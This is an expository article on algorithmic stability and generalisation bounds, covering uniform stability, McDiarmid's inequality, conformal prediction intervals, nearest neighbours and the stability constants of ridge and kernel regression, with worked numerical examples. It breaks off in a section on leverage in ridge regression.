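# Algorithmic stability and generalisation guarantees, from independent samples to time series

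## The problem: judging a predictor on the data that produced it

A procedure that learns from data is algorithmically stable if a small change to its training data, typically the removal or replacement of one example, changes its predictions only a little. Statisticians and computer scientists study stability because it bears on how far anyone can trust a predictor's performance on its training examples. If no single example affects the predictor much, its performance on those examples should be a fair guide to its performance on others. The idea dates from the 1970s. Researchers now use it to bound how much a predictor's error rises on new data, and to construct intervals that contain the next outcome with a stated probability.

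### Sample, predictor and risk

In supervised learning, each data point is a pair consisting of an input x (say, the floor area and age of a flat) and a response y (its price). A sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n such pairs zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The standard assumption is that the pairs are independent draws from a single unknown distribution, but this must be dropped when the data form a time series. A learning algorithm A takes the sample and returns a predictor A(S), a function from inputs to responses. Most of the theory also assumes that A(S) does not depend on the order of the pairs in S.

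A loss c(f(x), y) puts a number on how badly the prediction f(x) misses y. In regression this is often the squared difference; in classification it is often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and some bound M. The *risk* of a predictor f is its expected loss on a new pair (X, Y) from the same distribution, and its *empirical risk* is its average loss on the sample:

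R(f) = E[c(f(X), Y)],  Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

We can compute Rₙ(f) but not R(f), because we don't know the distribution. The *generalisation gap* of the trained predictor is R(A(S)) − Rₙ(A(S)), and a large positive gap means that the predictor looks better on the training data than it really is. A small gap does not make a predictor good. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always predicts zero has a gap close to zero but may be useless.

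Two algorithms will serve as running examples. Ridge regression fits a linear predictor w·x, choosing the coefficients w that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large coefficients, and the regularisation strength λ > 0 sets its weight. The larger λ is, the closer the coefficients stay to zero and the less any one data point can move them. The k-nearest-neighbours algorithm fits no formula. It stores the sample and predicts the response at a new input x as the average response (or, in classification, the majority label) of the k training points closest to x. One training point slightly influences predictions everywhere in ridge regression, but only locally in nearest neighbours. Replacing a point in nearest neighbours leaves most predictions unchanged and moves a few by up to 1/k of the range of the responses.

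### Where the law of large numbers stops

Take a predictor f that someone fixed before seeing the sample. Its losses on the n pairs are independent random numbers with mean R(f), so by the law of large numbers their average approaches R(f) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives the rate:

P(|R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/M²).

With M = 1 and a thousand data points, the chance that the empirical risk is off by 0.05 or more is at most 2e⁻⁵, or about 1.3 per cent.

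None of this carries over to A(S), because the trained predictor depends on the whole sample, and so does its loss on each pair. The losses are therefore no longer independent, and their mean need not equal the risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) give an extreme example in *Statistical Learning Theory*. Inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 for inputs below 0.5 and +1 for the rest. The classifier returns the stored label for any input in the training sample and +1 for any other input. Its empirical risk is 0, but its risk is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss, however large the sample is.

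That classifier is contrived, but the nearest-neighbour algorithm with k = 1 has the same defect, since every training point is its own nearest neighbour. Suppose the correct label is +1 everywhere and noise flips one label in ten. The best possible classifier always answers +1 and errs 10 per cent of the time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show that the one-nearest-neighbour classifier has zero training error but errs about 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) on new data, whatever the sample size.

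The obvious remedy is to test the predictor on data it has not seen. Given the training sample, the predictor is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, with the number m of fresh points in place of n. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, make this argument but raise the practical objection that statisticians rarely have m spare observations and would want to train on them too if they did. This objection motivates the search for a guarantee that uses the same data for both training and testing.

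### Bounding the class or bounding the algorithm

One way to get such a guarantee is to make it hold for all the candidate predictors at once, so that it applies whichever one the algorithm picks. If there are m candidates, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading empirical risk is at most the sum of the m separate chances, which is at most 2m exp(−2nε²/M²). This is m times the bound for a single candidate. For a hundred candidates, a thousand data points and the tolerance of 0.05 used above, the bound is about 1.35, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With two thousand data points, it falls below 1 per cent.

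Most classes of predictors are infinite, so we have to measure their richness instead of counting their predictors. The best-known measure is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. A theorem that *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents as the fundamental one of the field states that the empirical risks of all the classifiers in a class converge uniformly to their true risks if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

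One weakness of this approach is that it can prevent a large gap but not a large training error, and the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out. The paper adds that, after much investigation, it remains unclear whether explanations of this kind apply to practical neural networks. Stability does not prevent a large training error either, since an algorithm that always predicts zero is perfectly stable. A second weakness is that the bound depends only on the size of the space that the algorithm searches. The class of all nearest-neighbour classifiers has infinite VC dimension, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it, although the algorithm behaves quite well when k is large.

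Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, therefore instead bound the probability that the gap is large for the one predictor the algorithm returns, without considering the rest of the class. Their approach requires a limit on the algorithm's sensitivity to its data. The strongest version, uniform stability, requires that replacing any one training point changes the loss at any point by at most γ.

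The tool that turns limited sensitivity into a probability is the bounded-differences inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. In words: a quantity that depends on many independent data points, but only slightly on each, is very likely to be close to its average. In symbols, let F be a function of n independent data points, and suppose that replacing the i-th point, whatever the others are, changes F by at most bᵢ. Then

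P(F(S) − E[F(S)] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / Σᵢ bᵢ²).

The same bound holds for deviations below the average. As a check, let F be the empirical risk of a predictor fixed in advance. Replacing one pair changes only one of the n losses, so bᵢ = M/n, the sum of the bᵢ² is M²/n, and the bound has the same rate as Hoeffding's.

Now let F be the generalisation gap of a trained predictor. If replacing one point can change the predictor completely, bᵢ is of the order of M, the sum grows like nM², and the right-hand side is close to 1. If every bᵢ equals some b, the exponent is −2ε²/(nb²), so the bound is informative only when b is small compared with 1/√n, which stability can ensure.

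Concentration alone is not enough, because the gap can concentrate around a large value. The look-up classifier, for example, has a gap of exactly 1/2 on every sample. A proof must also show that the *average* gap is small. Uniform stability provides both concentration and a small average gap. It excludes the look-up classifier because removing a training point with label −1 changes the prediction at that point from right to wrong, and this dependence on having seen the point is also what causes the gap.

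### Prediction sets and coverage

A bound on the gap concerns an average over many future cases. Someone about to buy one particular flat would rather have a range of prices, with some assurance that the true price lies in it. Formally, the aim is a prediction set C(Xₙ₊₁), built from the n training pairs and the new input, such that

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is the *coverage*, and α = 0.1 means a target of 90 per cent. Coverage is an average over the training data and the new pair together, so it can be 90 per cent overall but 99 per cent for small flats and much lower for large ones.

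Neither guarantee is a good substitute for the other. If a price forecast has an expected absolute error of €10,000, Markov's inequality implies only that an interval extending €100,000 either side of the forecast has at least 90 per cent coverage. Such an interval is usually far too wide. Conversely, a 90 per cent coverage guarantee does not limit the size of the errors in the remaining 10 per cent of cases.

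One way to build a prediction interval is to take the 90 per cent quantile of the absolute training residuals |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| and use it as the half-width around each new prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, warn that such intervals typically contain the true response less than 90 per cent of the time, because overfitting makes the training residuals too small. They also construct cases in which the coverage is zero. With one-nearest-neighbour regression, if the training inputs are all distinct, every training residual is zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

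Split conformal prediction avoids this problem by dividing the data. With n = 200 and α = 0.1, for example, the method fits the predictor f on the first 100 pairs and computes its absolute residuals on the other 100. The 91st smallest of these residuals is q. For any even split, q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n/2 + 1)⌉-th smallest. The prediction set for a new input Xₙ₊₁ is the interval from f(Xₙ₊₁) − q to f(Xₙ₊₁) + q.

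The proof rests on *exchangeability*. Data points are exchangeable if no reordering changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite population, even though they are not independent. Once f is fixed, the 100 held-out residuals and the residual of the new point are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks (leaving ties aside). It is therefore no larger than q with probability 91/101, just over 90 per cent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the coverage guarantee holds even if f is an extremely poor model or the sample is small; a poor model produces wide sets.

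Half the data are then not used for training, which can make the intervals noticeably wider when there are few data points. Leave-one-out methods such as the jackknife avoid this by training on nearly all the data, but the validity of their intervals depends on how much the predictor changes when one point is removed. These methods therefore need stability too, but only at the new point, which is a weaker requirement than uniform stability.

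Both kinds of guarantee can fail when the data have a time order, because McDiarmid's inequality assumes independence and the ranking argument assumes exchangeability. Daily temperatures over a year are neither independent nor exchangeable, since shuffling the days would give a sequence unlike real weather.

### A short history

The first quantitative results concerned nearest neighbours. *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* (Rogers and Wagner, 1978) bounded the error of the leave-one-out estimate of risk for classifiers that use only the k nearest points, and Devroye and Wagner sharpened this in 1979 to bounds that shrink exponentially with n. Their second paper that year, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, showed that for any classification rule that disregards the order of the sample, the mean squared error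 of the leave-one-out estimate is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that deleting one training point changes the decision at a new input. For k nearest neighbours that probability is at most k/n, since the deleted point has to be among the k nearest to change the decision. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff combined the idea with McDiarmid's inequality, defined uniform stability, and proved that ridge regression and support vector machines have it. Work on their bounds continues, and *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed a logarithmic factor that earlier improvements had left. In 2010 Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh extended the theory to dependent data under mixing, which means that the dependence between past and future fades as the time between them grows. From 2016 on, Lukas Steinberger and Hannes Leeb used stability to prove that jackknife prediction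 intervals have roughly the right coverage, and Barber and colleagues showed what can and cannot be guaranteed without it. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) brings these two lines of work together by studying jackknife intervals for time series, where deleting one point at a time turns out not to be enough.

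## Uniform stability and the proof that it bounds the gap

### The definition

Write c(f, z) for the loss of a predictor f at a point z = (x, y), and Sⁱ for the sample that results from putting another point z′ in place of zᵢ. A learning algorithm A has uniform stability γ if

|c(A(S), z) − c(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ γ  for every sample S, every position i, every replacement z′ and every z.

Nothing in this definition is random, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it deliberately stringent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the test point z need not have any connection with either sample. It may even be a point that the distribution never produces. In return, γ depends only on the algorithm, the loss and n, so we can work it out on paper without knowing the distribution.

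The simplest regression algorithm ignores the inputs and predicts the mean of the training responses. If all responses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of them moves the mean by at most 1/n, so the algorithm has γ = 1/n under the absolute loss |f(x) − y|. Ridge regression with a fixed λ also has γ of order 1/n when the data are bounded.

Bousquet and Elisseeff originally defined uniform stability by comparing A(S) with the predictor that A returns when one point is deleted from S. If deleting a point changes the loss anywhere by at most η, then γ ≤ 2η, because we can get from S to Sⁱ by deleting zᵢ and then adding z′, and each step changes the loss by at most η. The factor of two is a worst case. For the mean predictor, deletion and replacement both have the constant 1/n, so the conversion gives 2/n, twice the true value.

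A bound on the effect of replacing a point does not imply a bound on the effect of deleting one. An algorithm that predicts 0 when the sample size is even and 1 when it is odd has γ = 0, because replacing a point never changes its predictions, but deleting a point changes all of them. From here on, γ refers to replacement.

### The average gap

The proof that uniform stability limits the gap starts with its expectation. Let z′ be a fresh draw from the distribution, independent of S. Then the expected risk of the trained predictor is

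E[R(A(S))] = E[c(A(S), z′)].

This step already uses independence. If z′ depended on S, its expected loss given S would not in general be the risk of A(S).

The expected empirical risk is the average over i of E[c(A(S), zᵢ)], where the test point belongs to the training sample. Now swap the roles of zᵢ and z′. All n + 1 points are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swap leaves the expectation unchanged. It turns the sample S into Sⁱ and the test point zᵢ into z′:

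E[c(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[c(A(Sⁱ), z′)].

Exchangeability of the n + 1 points would be enough for the swap itself. Subtracting the two expectations gives

E[R(A(S)) − Rₙ(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[c(A(S), z′) − c(A(Sⁱ), z′)].

Each term on the right compares two predictors at the same point z′, one trained on a sample that contains z′ and the other on a sample that does not. If the algorithm has uniform stability γ, no term exceeds γ in absolute value, and neither does the expected gap.

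The identity holds for every algorithm with a bounded loss, whether or not the algorithm is stable. It shows that the expected gap is how much including the test point in the sample lowers the expected loss there. For the look-up classifier, the expected loss at z′ is 1/2 when z′ is not in the sample and 0 when it is, so the gap is 1/2.

It also follows that an algorithm that fits its training data perfectly but has expected risk r must have γ ≥ r. So on noisy data, no interpolating algorithm can have a small γ, however much data it gets. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) raise this difficulty for deep learning, where models often reach zero training error, in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. They add that weaker forms of stability can still be informative about interpolating rules such as one-nearest-neighbour.

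Even for well-behaved algorithms, the worst-case bound from uniform stability can be larger than the expected gap. Under squared loss, the mean predictor has γ just below 2/n. Its expected risk is σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² is the variance of the responses, and its expected training error is σ²(1 − 1/n), so the expected gap is 2σ²/n. Since responses between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, this gap is at most 1/(2n), about a quarter of the uniform stability bound.

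### From the average to a single sample

A small expected gap does not guarantee a small gap on the sample at hand. An algorithm could have a gap of +0.3 on half of all samples and −0.3 on the other half, for an average of zero. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that Markov's inequality cannot rule this out, because it applies only to non-negative quantities and the gap can be negative. They add that the probability of a large gap matters in practice because people run an algorithm many times with different settings and keep the version with the lowest training error.

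McDiarmid's inequality supplies the missing concentration once we know how far one replacement can move the gap. Replace zᵢ by z′. The risk is an average of losses over all possible test points, and each loss changes by at most γ, so the risk does too. In the empirical risk, n − 1 of the terms keep their test point and change by at most γ each. In the remaining term both the predictor and the test point change, so it can move by as much as M, but it has weight 1/n. The gap therefore moves by at most

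γ + γ + M/n = 2γ + M/n.

The sum of the squared movements over the n positions is n(2γ + M/n)², or (2nγ + M)²/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives

P(gap − E[gap] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε² / (2nγ + M)²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, solve for ε, and add the bound γ on the expected gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A(S)) ≤ Rₙ(A(S)) + γ + (2nγ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* states the result in this form. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem has 2η in place of γ and 4nη in place of 2nγ, which is the same bound after conversion from deletion.

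The proof needs independence again here, because McDiarmid's inequality requires it, and this time exchangeability is not enough. Unlike the swap, the inequality does not require the points to have the same distribution, as its statement in *McDiarmid's Inequality* (Hsu, 2024) shows.

With n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.0122, which is also the whole bound for a predictor fixed in advance (γ = 0). For γ = 1/n, the factor in front of the root is 3 and the bound is about 0.037. An analyst who uses the mean predictor under absolute loss can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its risk exceeds its training error by at most 0.037. If the analyst tries twenty algorithms, all with γ = 1/n, and wants the guarantee for whichever one looks best, dividing δ by twenty is enough. The bound rises only to about 0.052, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

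For γ = 1/√n = 0.01, the factor is 201 and the bound is about 2.5. Since the loss never exceeds 1, this says nothing. Nor would more data help, because the part that comes from stability is

2nγ √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) = γ √(2n ln(1/δ)),

which for γ = 1/√n equals √(2 ln 20), about 2.45, at every sample size. The expected gap, meanwhile, is at most 0.01. For the bound to shrink to zero, γ must fall faster than 1/√n, and for it to shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n, γ must be of order 1/n.

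This failure matters because γ of order 1/√n is common. Feldman and Vondrák point out that regularised convex learning and gradient descent on smooth convex losses both reach their best expected loss when γ is of this order. The fault is in the proof rather than the stability assumption, because later arguments remove the extra factor of √n, including the one in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026).

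### Classifiers that can flip a label

The definition is too strict for the most familiar loss in classification, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This loss can only change by 0 or 1, so if γ < 1, replacing one training point can never change a prediction. We can turn any sample into any other by replacing its points one at a time, so the algorithm must return the same classifier whatever the data. Any algorithm whose classifier depends on the data therefore has γ = 1.

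An algorithm that chooses the best of a finite list of classifiers can have poor uniform stability even if its choice rarely changes. Suppose there are two candidates, and on 10,000 points the first makes 500 errors and the second 501. Replace one point that only the second gets wrong with one that only the first gets wrong. The totals are now 501 and 500, so the algorithm switches to the second candidate. Such a near-tie may be very unlikely, but uniform stability requires a bound that holds for every sample.

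Bousquet and Elisseeff get around the problem by using algorithms, such as support vector machines, that return a real number whose sign is the predicted label and whose size expresses confidence. For labels y = ±1 and a margin ρ > 0, they replace the 0-1 loss with one that equals 1 when y·f(x) ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 as y·f(x) rises to ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The slope is 1/ρ, so if replacing a training point moves f(x) by at most a, the new loss changes by at most a/ρ. The new loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so the bound with γ = a/ρ and M = 1 also limits the probability of a wrong label, provided we measure the training error with the new loss.

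However, correct predictions that fall within the margin ρ count as partial errors. A smaller ρ means fewer of these partial errors but a larger γ. With a = 1/n and the same n and δ as before, the added term is 0.037 for ρ = 1 and about 0.26 for ρ = 0.1. The margin must not depend on the data, although Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a slightly weaker version that holds simultaneously for all margins up to a fixed limit.

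Another option is to randomise the prediction and require only that the probability of each label change by at most γ. *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (Dagan and Feldman, 2019) takes this approach. Its algorithm uses a random part of the sample to reduce the class of classifiers to a finite list, keeping one classifier for each way the class can label those points. It then picks a classifier from the list at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the classifier's number of training errors. A single example has little influence on the list, since it probably was not in the random part, and little influence on which classifier is picked from the list.

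For a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm needs about d/(αγ) + d/α² examples, up to constants and logarithms, to come within α of the best error rate in the class. Dagan and Feldman show that this is nearly the smallest number possible. The older method, which averages classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, needs about d/(γα²). With d = 10, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs 11,000 examples and the older method needs 100,000. Stable classification is therefore possible under the 0-1 loss, though not with deterministic classifiers.

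### Nearest neighbours

Bousquet and Elisseeff give nearest neighbours only the trivial uniform stability, the full range of the responses. That is right for k = 1, and for majority votes under 0-1 loss. If the algorithm instead averages the k responses, then γ = 1/k for responses between 0 and 1 under absolute loss, but this is still a poor constant. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, it equals 1/√n, for which the bound was 2.5. To bring the bound down to 0.1, we would need k of about 2,800, which is more than a quarter of the sample, and the method would hardly be local.

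By contrast, the average change in the prediction at a fresh test point is at most 1/n, whatever k is. A given training point is among the k nearest with probability k/n, and deleting it then changes the prediction by at most 1/k. For majority votes, the corresponding quantity is the probability that the deletion flips the label. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a bound on this probability of (4/n)√(k/2π) from Devroye and Wagner, which is about 0.0016 with the same n and k.

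Averages like these give weaker guarantees. Bousquet and Elisseeff call the average change at a fresh point *hypothesis stability*. When it is at most h, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the risk exceeds the leave-one-out error by no more than

√((M² + 6Mnh) / (2nδ)).

For h = 1/n and the usual values, this is about 0.084, which is not bad. But δ is no longer inside a logarithm, so reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 increases the bound tenfold, to 0.84, while the uniform-stability bound for γ = 1/n increases only from 0.037 to 0.059. The guarantee is also for the leave-one-out error rather than the training error. For one-nearest-neighbour it has to be, because the training error is always zero when the inputs are distinct.

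Uniform stability is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. Nearest neighbours are useful despite failing the worst-case test, and *Foundations of Machine Learning* mentions that the Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, may also generalise well without being uniformly stable.

### Stability at almost every sample

A natural compromise is to keep the exponential bound but tolerate rare exceptions. In *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013), work dating from 2002, Kutin and Niyogi start by allowing a small fraction ν of bad draws of the sample and the replacement point. For all other draws, the loss must change by at most γ at every z. This condition covers choosing from a finite list when one candidate is strictly better than the rest. Near-ties then become exponentially rare as n grows, and outside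 them a replacement leaves the choice, and so the loss, unchanged.

This condition is still too strict for some simple learners. Suppose that the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the true label switches from −1 to +1 at an unknown threshold. Kutin and Niyogi consider an algorithm that places its own threshold between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, at a position that depends on the mean of all the inputs. Replacing almost any example shifts this mean and so moves the threshold. The predicted label then changes for inputs between the old threshold and the new one, so the largest change in loss is 1 on practically every sample. The shift is harmless, however, because new inputs seldom fall between the two thresholds.

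The proof of the classical bound doesn't need to control the loss at every z, which suggests an alternative condition. Kutin and Niyogi's *training stability* requires that replacing a sample point with a fresh one change both the loss at the fresh point and the average loss over the other n − 1 points by at most γ. Each requirement may fail with probability ν. By the same swap as before, the first requirement limits the expected gap to γ + νM. It also keeps the risk steady, while the second keeps the training error steady.

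They also show that a stable risk alone is not enough to bound the gap. A classifier that returns the stored label within a tiny distance of each training point, and +1 everywhere else, has a risk that barely changes when one point changes. But its training error is zero and its gap does not shrink, much as with the look-up classifier.

When a classification algorithm minimises the training error on noise-free data over a class containing the true rule, it has training stability with an exponentially small ν for all distributions if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. In that setting, this relaxed condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient for generalisation, whereas uniform stability is only sufficient.

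The bound that follows is much weaker in its constants. If ν is exponentially small in n and γ is of order 1/n, then for large enough n and for ε within a certain range,

P(|gap| > ε) ≤ 4 exp(−nε² / (1440(nγ + M)²)).

With γ = 1/n, M = 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives an ε of about 1.6 at n = 10,000, which is too large to be useful. Matching the classical bound's 0.037 would take about 18 million examples. The result is therefore more useful for showing how fast the bound shrinks as n grows than for bounding the gap on a particular data set.

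The demand on ν is the more serious restriction. Kontorovich (2013) notes in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* that the method cannot give exponential concentration unless the exceptions are exponentially rare, and that many natural algorithms do not satisfy this. For the maximum-margin hyperplane, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, Kutin and Niyogi show only that ν is at most twice the expected number of support points, the examples on the edge of the margin, divided by n + 1. With three such points on average and n = 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.0006, but a ν that falls like 1/n is far too large for their exponential bound.

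Kontorovich avoids exceptional sets by replacing the largest possible effect of a data point with a measure of its typical effect under the distribution. This measure can be finite even when the loss is unbounded, but the resulting exponent is a quarter of McDiarmid's. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen describe a 2026 framework by Lei and colleagues that requires only certain moments of the effect to be finite. Part of its failure probability then falls as a power of the deviation instead of exponentially.

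## Why ridge regression and kernel methods are stable

Uniform stability is a severe condition, but a large family of standard algorithms meets it with γ of order 1/n. Each of them chooses the predictor h that minimises

F_S(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(h, zᵢ) + λ‖h‖².

The penalty makes this objective curve upwards in every direction, so a small change to the objective cannot move its minimum far. Replacing one training point is a small change because it affects only one of the n loss terms.

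### Kernels

Ridge regression with predictions w·x can fit only linear relationships. Kernel methods keep the same mathematics but allow curved ones. A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric function that scores the similarity of two inputs, with the condition that the matrix of its values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. The predictors are weighted sums of such similarities,

h(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ K(uⱼ, x), with ‖h‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ K(uᵢ, uⱼ),

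together with the limits of such sums. Mathematicians call this set of functions a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The name comes from the reproducing property: the value of h at x equals the inner product of h with the function K(x, ·). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

|h(x)| ≤ ‖h‖ √K(x, x) ≤ κ‖h‖,

where κ² is an upper bound on K(x, x). So a function with a small norm is small everywhere, and two predictors whose difference has a small norm make nearly the same prediction at every input. The proof needs nothing else about kernels.

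With the linear kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′, the method is ordinary ridge regression, ‖h‖ = ‖w‖, and κ is the length of the longest possible input. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²) has K(x, x) = 1, so κ = 1 however large the inputs are.

### The proof

Suppose that the loss is convex in the prediction and has Lipschitz constant σ, meaning that changing a prediction by a changes the loss by at most σa. The average loss is then convex, and adding λ‖h‖² makes F_S strongly convex. For any two functions u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

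F_S(u + t(v − u)) ≤ (1 − t)F_S(u) + tF_S(v) − λt(1 − t)‖v − u‖².

Let u be the minimiser. The left-hand side is then at least F_S(u). Subtracting F_S(u) from both sides, dividing by t and letting t go to 0 gives

F_S(v) − F_S(u) ≥ λ‖v − u‖².

Any function at a distance from the minimiser therefore has an objective that is higher by at least λ times the squared distance.

Now let h be the minimiser for the sample S and h′ the minimiser for Sⁱ, in which z′ has taken the place of zᵢ. Apply the inequality twice, once to each objective, and add:

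2λ‖h′ − h‖² ≤ [F_S(h′) − F_S(h)] + [F_Sⁱ(h) − F_Sⁱ(h′)].

On the right-hand side the penalties cancel, and so do the losses at the n − 1 points that the samples share. What remains is

(1/n) [c(h′, zᵢ) − c(h, zᵢ) + c(h, z′) − c(h′, z′)].

Each of the two differences is at most σ times the change in a prediction, which is at most κ‖h′ − h‖. Hence 2λ‖h′ − h‖² ≤ 2σκ‖h′ − h‖/n, so ‖h′ − h‖ ≤ σκ/(λn). Using the Lipschitz constant and the kernel bound once more, the loss at any point z changes by at most σκ‖h′ − h‖, and therefore

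γ ≤ σ²κ²/(λn).

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, give this constant and later use it for dependent data. Bousquet and Elisseeff get half of it, σ²κ²/(2λn), because they delete a point and still divide the other losses by n. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, get twice Mohri and Rostamizadeh's constant because they apply the strong convexity inequality to only one of the two objectives.

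The argument requires a strongly convex penalty, so it fails for the Lasso, whose penalty is a sum of absolute values. *Infinite-Dimensional Spherical Kernel ridge Regression* (2026) applies the argument to responses that lie on a sphere, and *Neighborhood Stability in Double/Debiased Machine Learning with Dependent Data* (2025) extends the deletion version to whole neighbourhoods of points, with a bound proportional to the number of points deleted.

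### Support vector methods

A support vector machine classifies by the sign of h(x) and trains with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·h(x)), for labels y = ±1. Support vector regression uses the absolute error but ignores errors smaller than some tolerance ε. Both losses have slope at most 1, so σ = 1 and both methods have

γ ≤ κ²/(λn).

With κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001. For the classifier, κ²/(λn) also limits how much h(x) itself can change, so we can use the margin loss of the previous section with ρ = 1 and M = 1. The classical bound then guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is at most 0.26 above the average margin loss on the training data. With λ = 1, it is at most 0.037 above.

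For regression we also need an upper limit M on the loss. We can get one by comparing h with the function that always predicts zero. Since h minimises the objective, λ‖h‖² ≤ F_S(h) ≤ F_S(0). If the labels lie in [0, B], then F_S(0) ≤ B and |h(x)| ≤ κ√(B/λ), so the absolute error is at most κ√(B/λ) + B. Bousquet and Elisseeff left out the final B, which Mohri and Rostamizadeh restored.

These results concern support vector methods without the unpenalised constant term b that practitioners usually add to h(x). Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis could include b. In general it cannot. Suppose 10,001 training points all have the input 0 and the kernel is linear, so that the prediction at 0 is just b. If 5,001 labels are −1 and 5,000 are +1, the hinge loss is smallest at b = −1. Changing one label from −1 to +1 reverses the majority and moves b to +1, so the predicted label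 at 0 changes for every λ.

### The constant for ridge regression

The squared loss (h(x) − y)² has no Lipschitz constant over the whole real line, because its slope 2(h(x) − y) grows with the error. So σ exists only if both labels and predictions are bounded. Ridge regression is not uniformly stable without a bound on the labels, because its predictions are linear in the labels and one extreme enough label can move them by any amount.

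Suppose, then, that the labels lie in [0, B]. If the predictions do too, the slope is at most 2B and the general result becomes

γ ≤ 4κ²B²/(λn).

Mohri and Rostamizadeh state this constant for kernel ridge regression, and Bousquet and Elisseeff give the deletion version, 2κ²B²/(λn). The published paper, *Stability Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2010), still takes σ = 2B. But ridge regression does not keep its predictions between 0 and B. For example, a line through the origin that fits positive labels at positive inputs gives negative predictions at negative inputs. Bousquet and Elisseeff's lemma requires taking σ over the whole range of possible predictions.

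Comparison with the zero function gives that range. Here F_S(0) ≤ B², so |h(x)| ≤ κB/√λ and σ = 2B(1 + κ/√λ). The bound becomes

γ ≤ 4κ²B²(1 + κ/√λ)²/(λn).

With κ = B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the first formula gives 0.004 and the second about 0.069.

The smaller constant is wrong, not just unproven, as an example shows. Ridge regression with one input variable has the solution w = Σxᵢyᵢ/(Σxᵢ² + nλ). For 10,000 training points with input 0.3 and label 1, w is 3,000/1,900, or 1.5789. Replacing one of them with a point that has input −1 and label 1 lowers w to 1.5775. At a test point with input −1 and label 1, the squared error then falls from 6.6510 to 6.6435. This difference of 0.0074 is nearly twice what the smaller constant allows, although every input lies in [−1, 1] and every label in [0, 1].

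The larger constant is larger than necessary. Rescaling the minimiser h cannot lower the objective, so the derivative of F_S(th) with respect to t is zero at t = 1. Hence λ‖h‖² equals the average of h(xᵢ)(yᵢ − h(xᵢ)), and no such product can exceed B²/4. Predictions are therefore at most κB/(2√λ) in size, half the previous limit, and the bound on γ in the numerical example drops from 0.069 to 0.027. The true value lies between 0.0074 and 0.027.

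Even 0.027 is too large to make the classical high-probability bound useful, since the bound is about 6.6 and the loss cannot exceed 6.7. Clipping the predictions to [0, B] after training reduces M to 1 and the bound on γ to 0.010. Clipping never increases the error, because the labels lie in that interval, and it never moves two predictions further apart. With clipping, the classical bound is still useless at λ = 0.1, but it falls to 0.16 at λ = 1.

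### What deleting a point actually does

For ridge regression we can calculate the effect of deleting a point exactly, without retraining. Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value at xᵢ and eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ the residual. The *leverage* gᵢ is the amount by which ŷᵢ moves when yᵢ increases by one unit. With X the matrix whose rows are the inputs,

gᵢ = xᵢ·G⁻¹xᵢ, where G = XᵀX + nλI.

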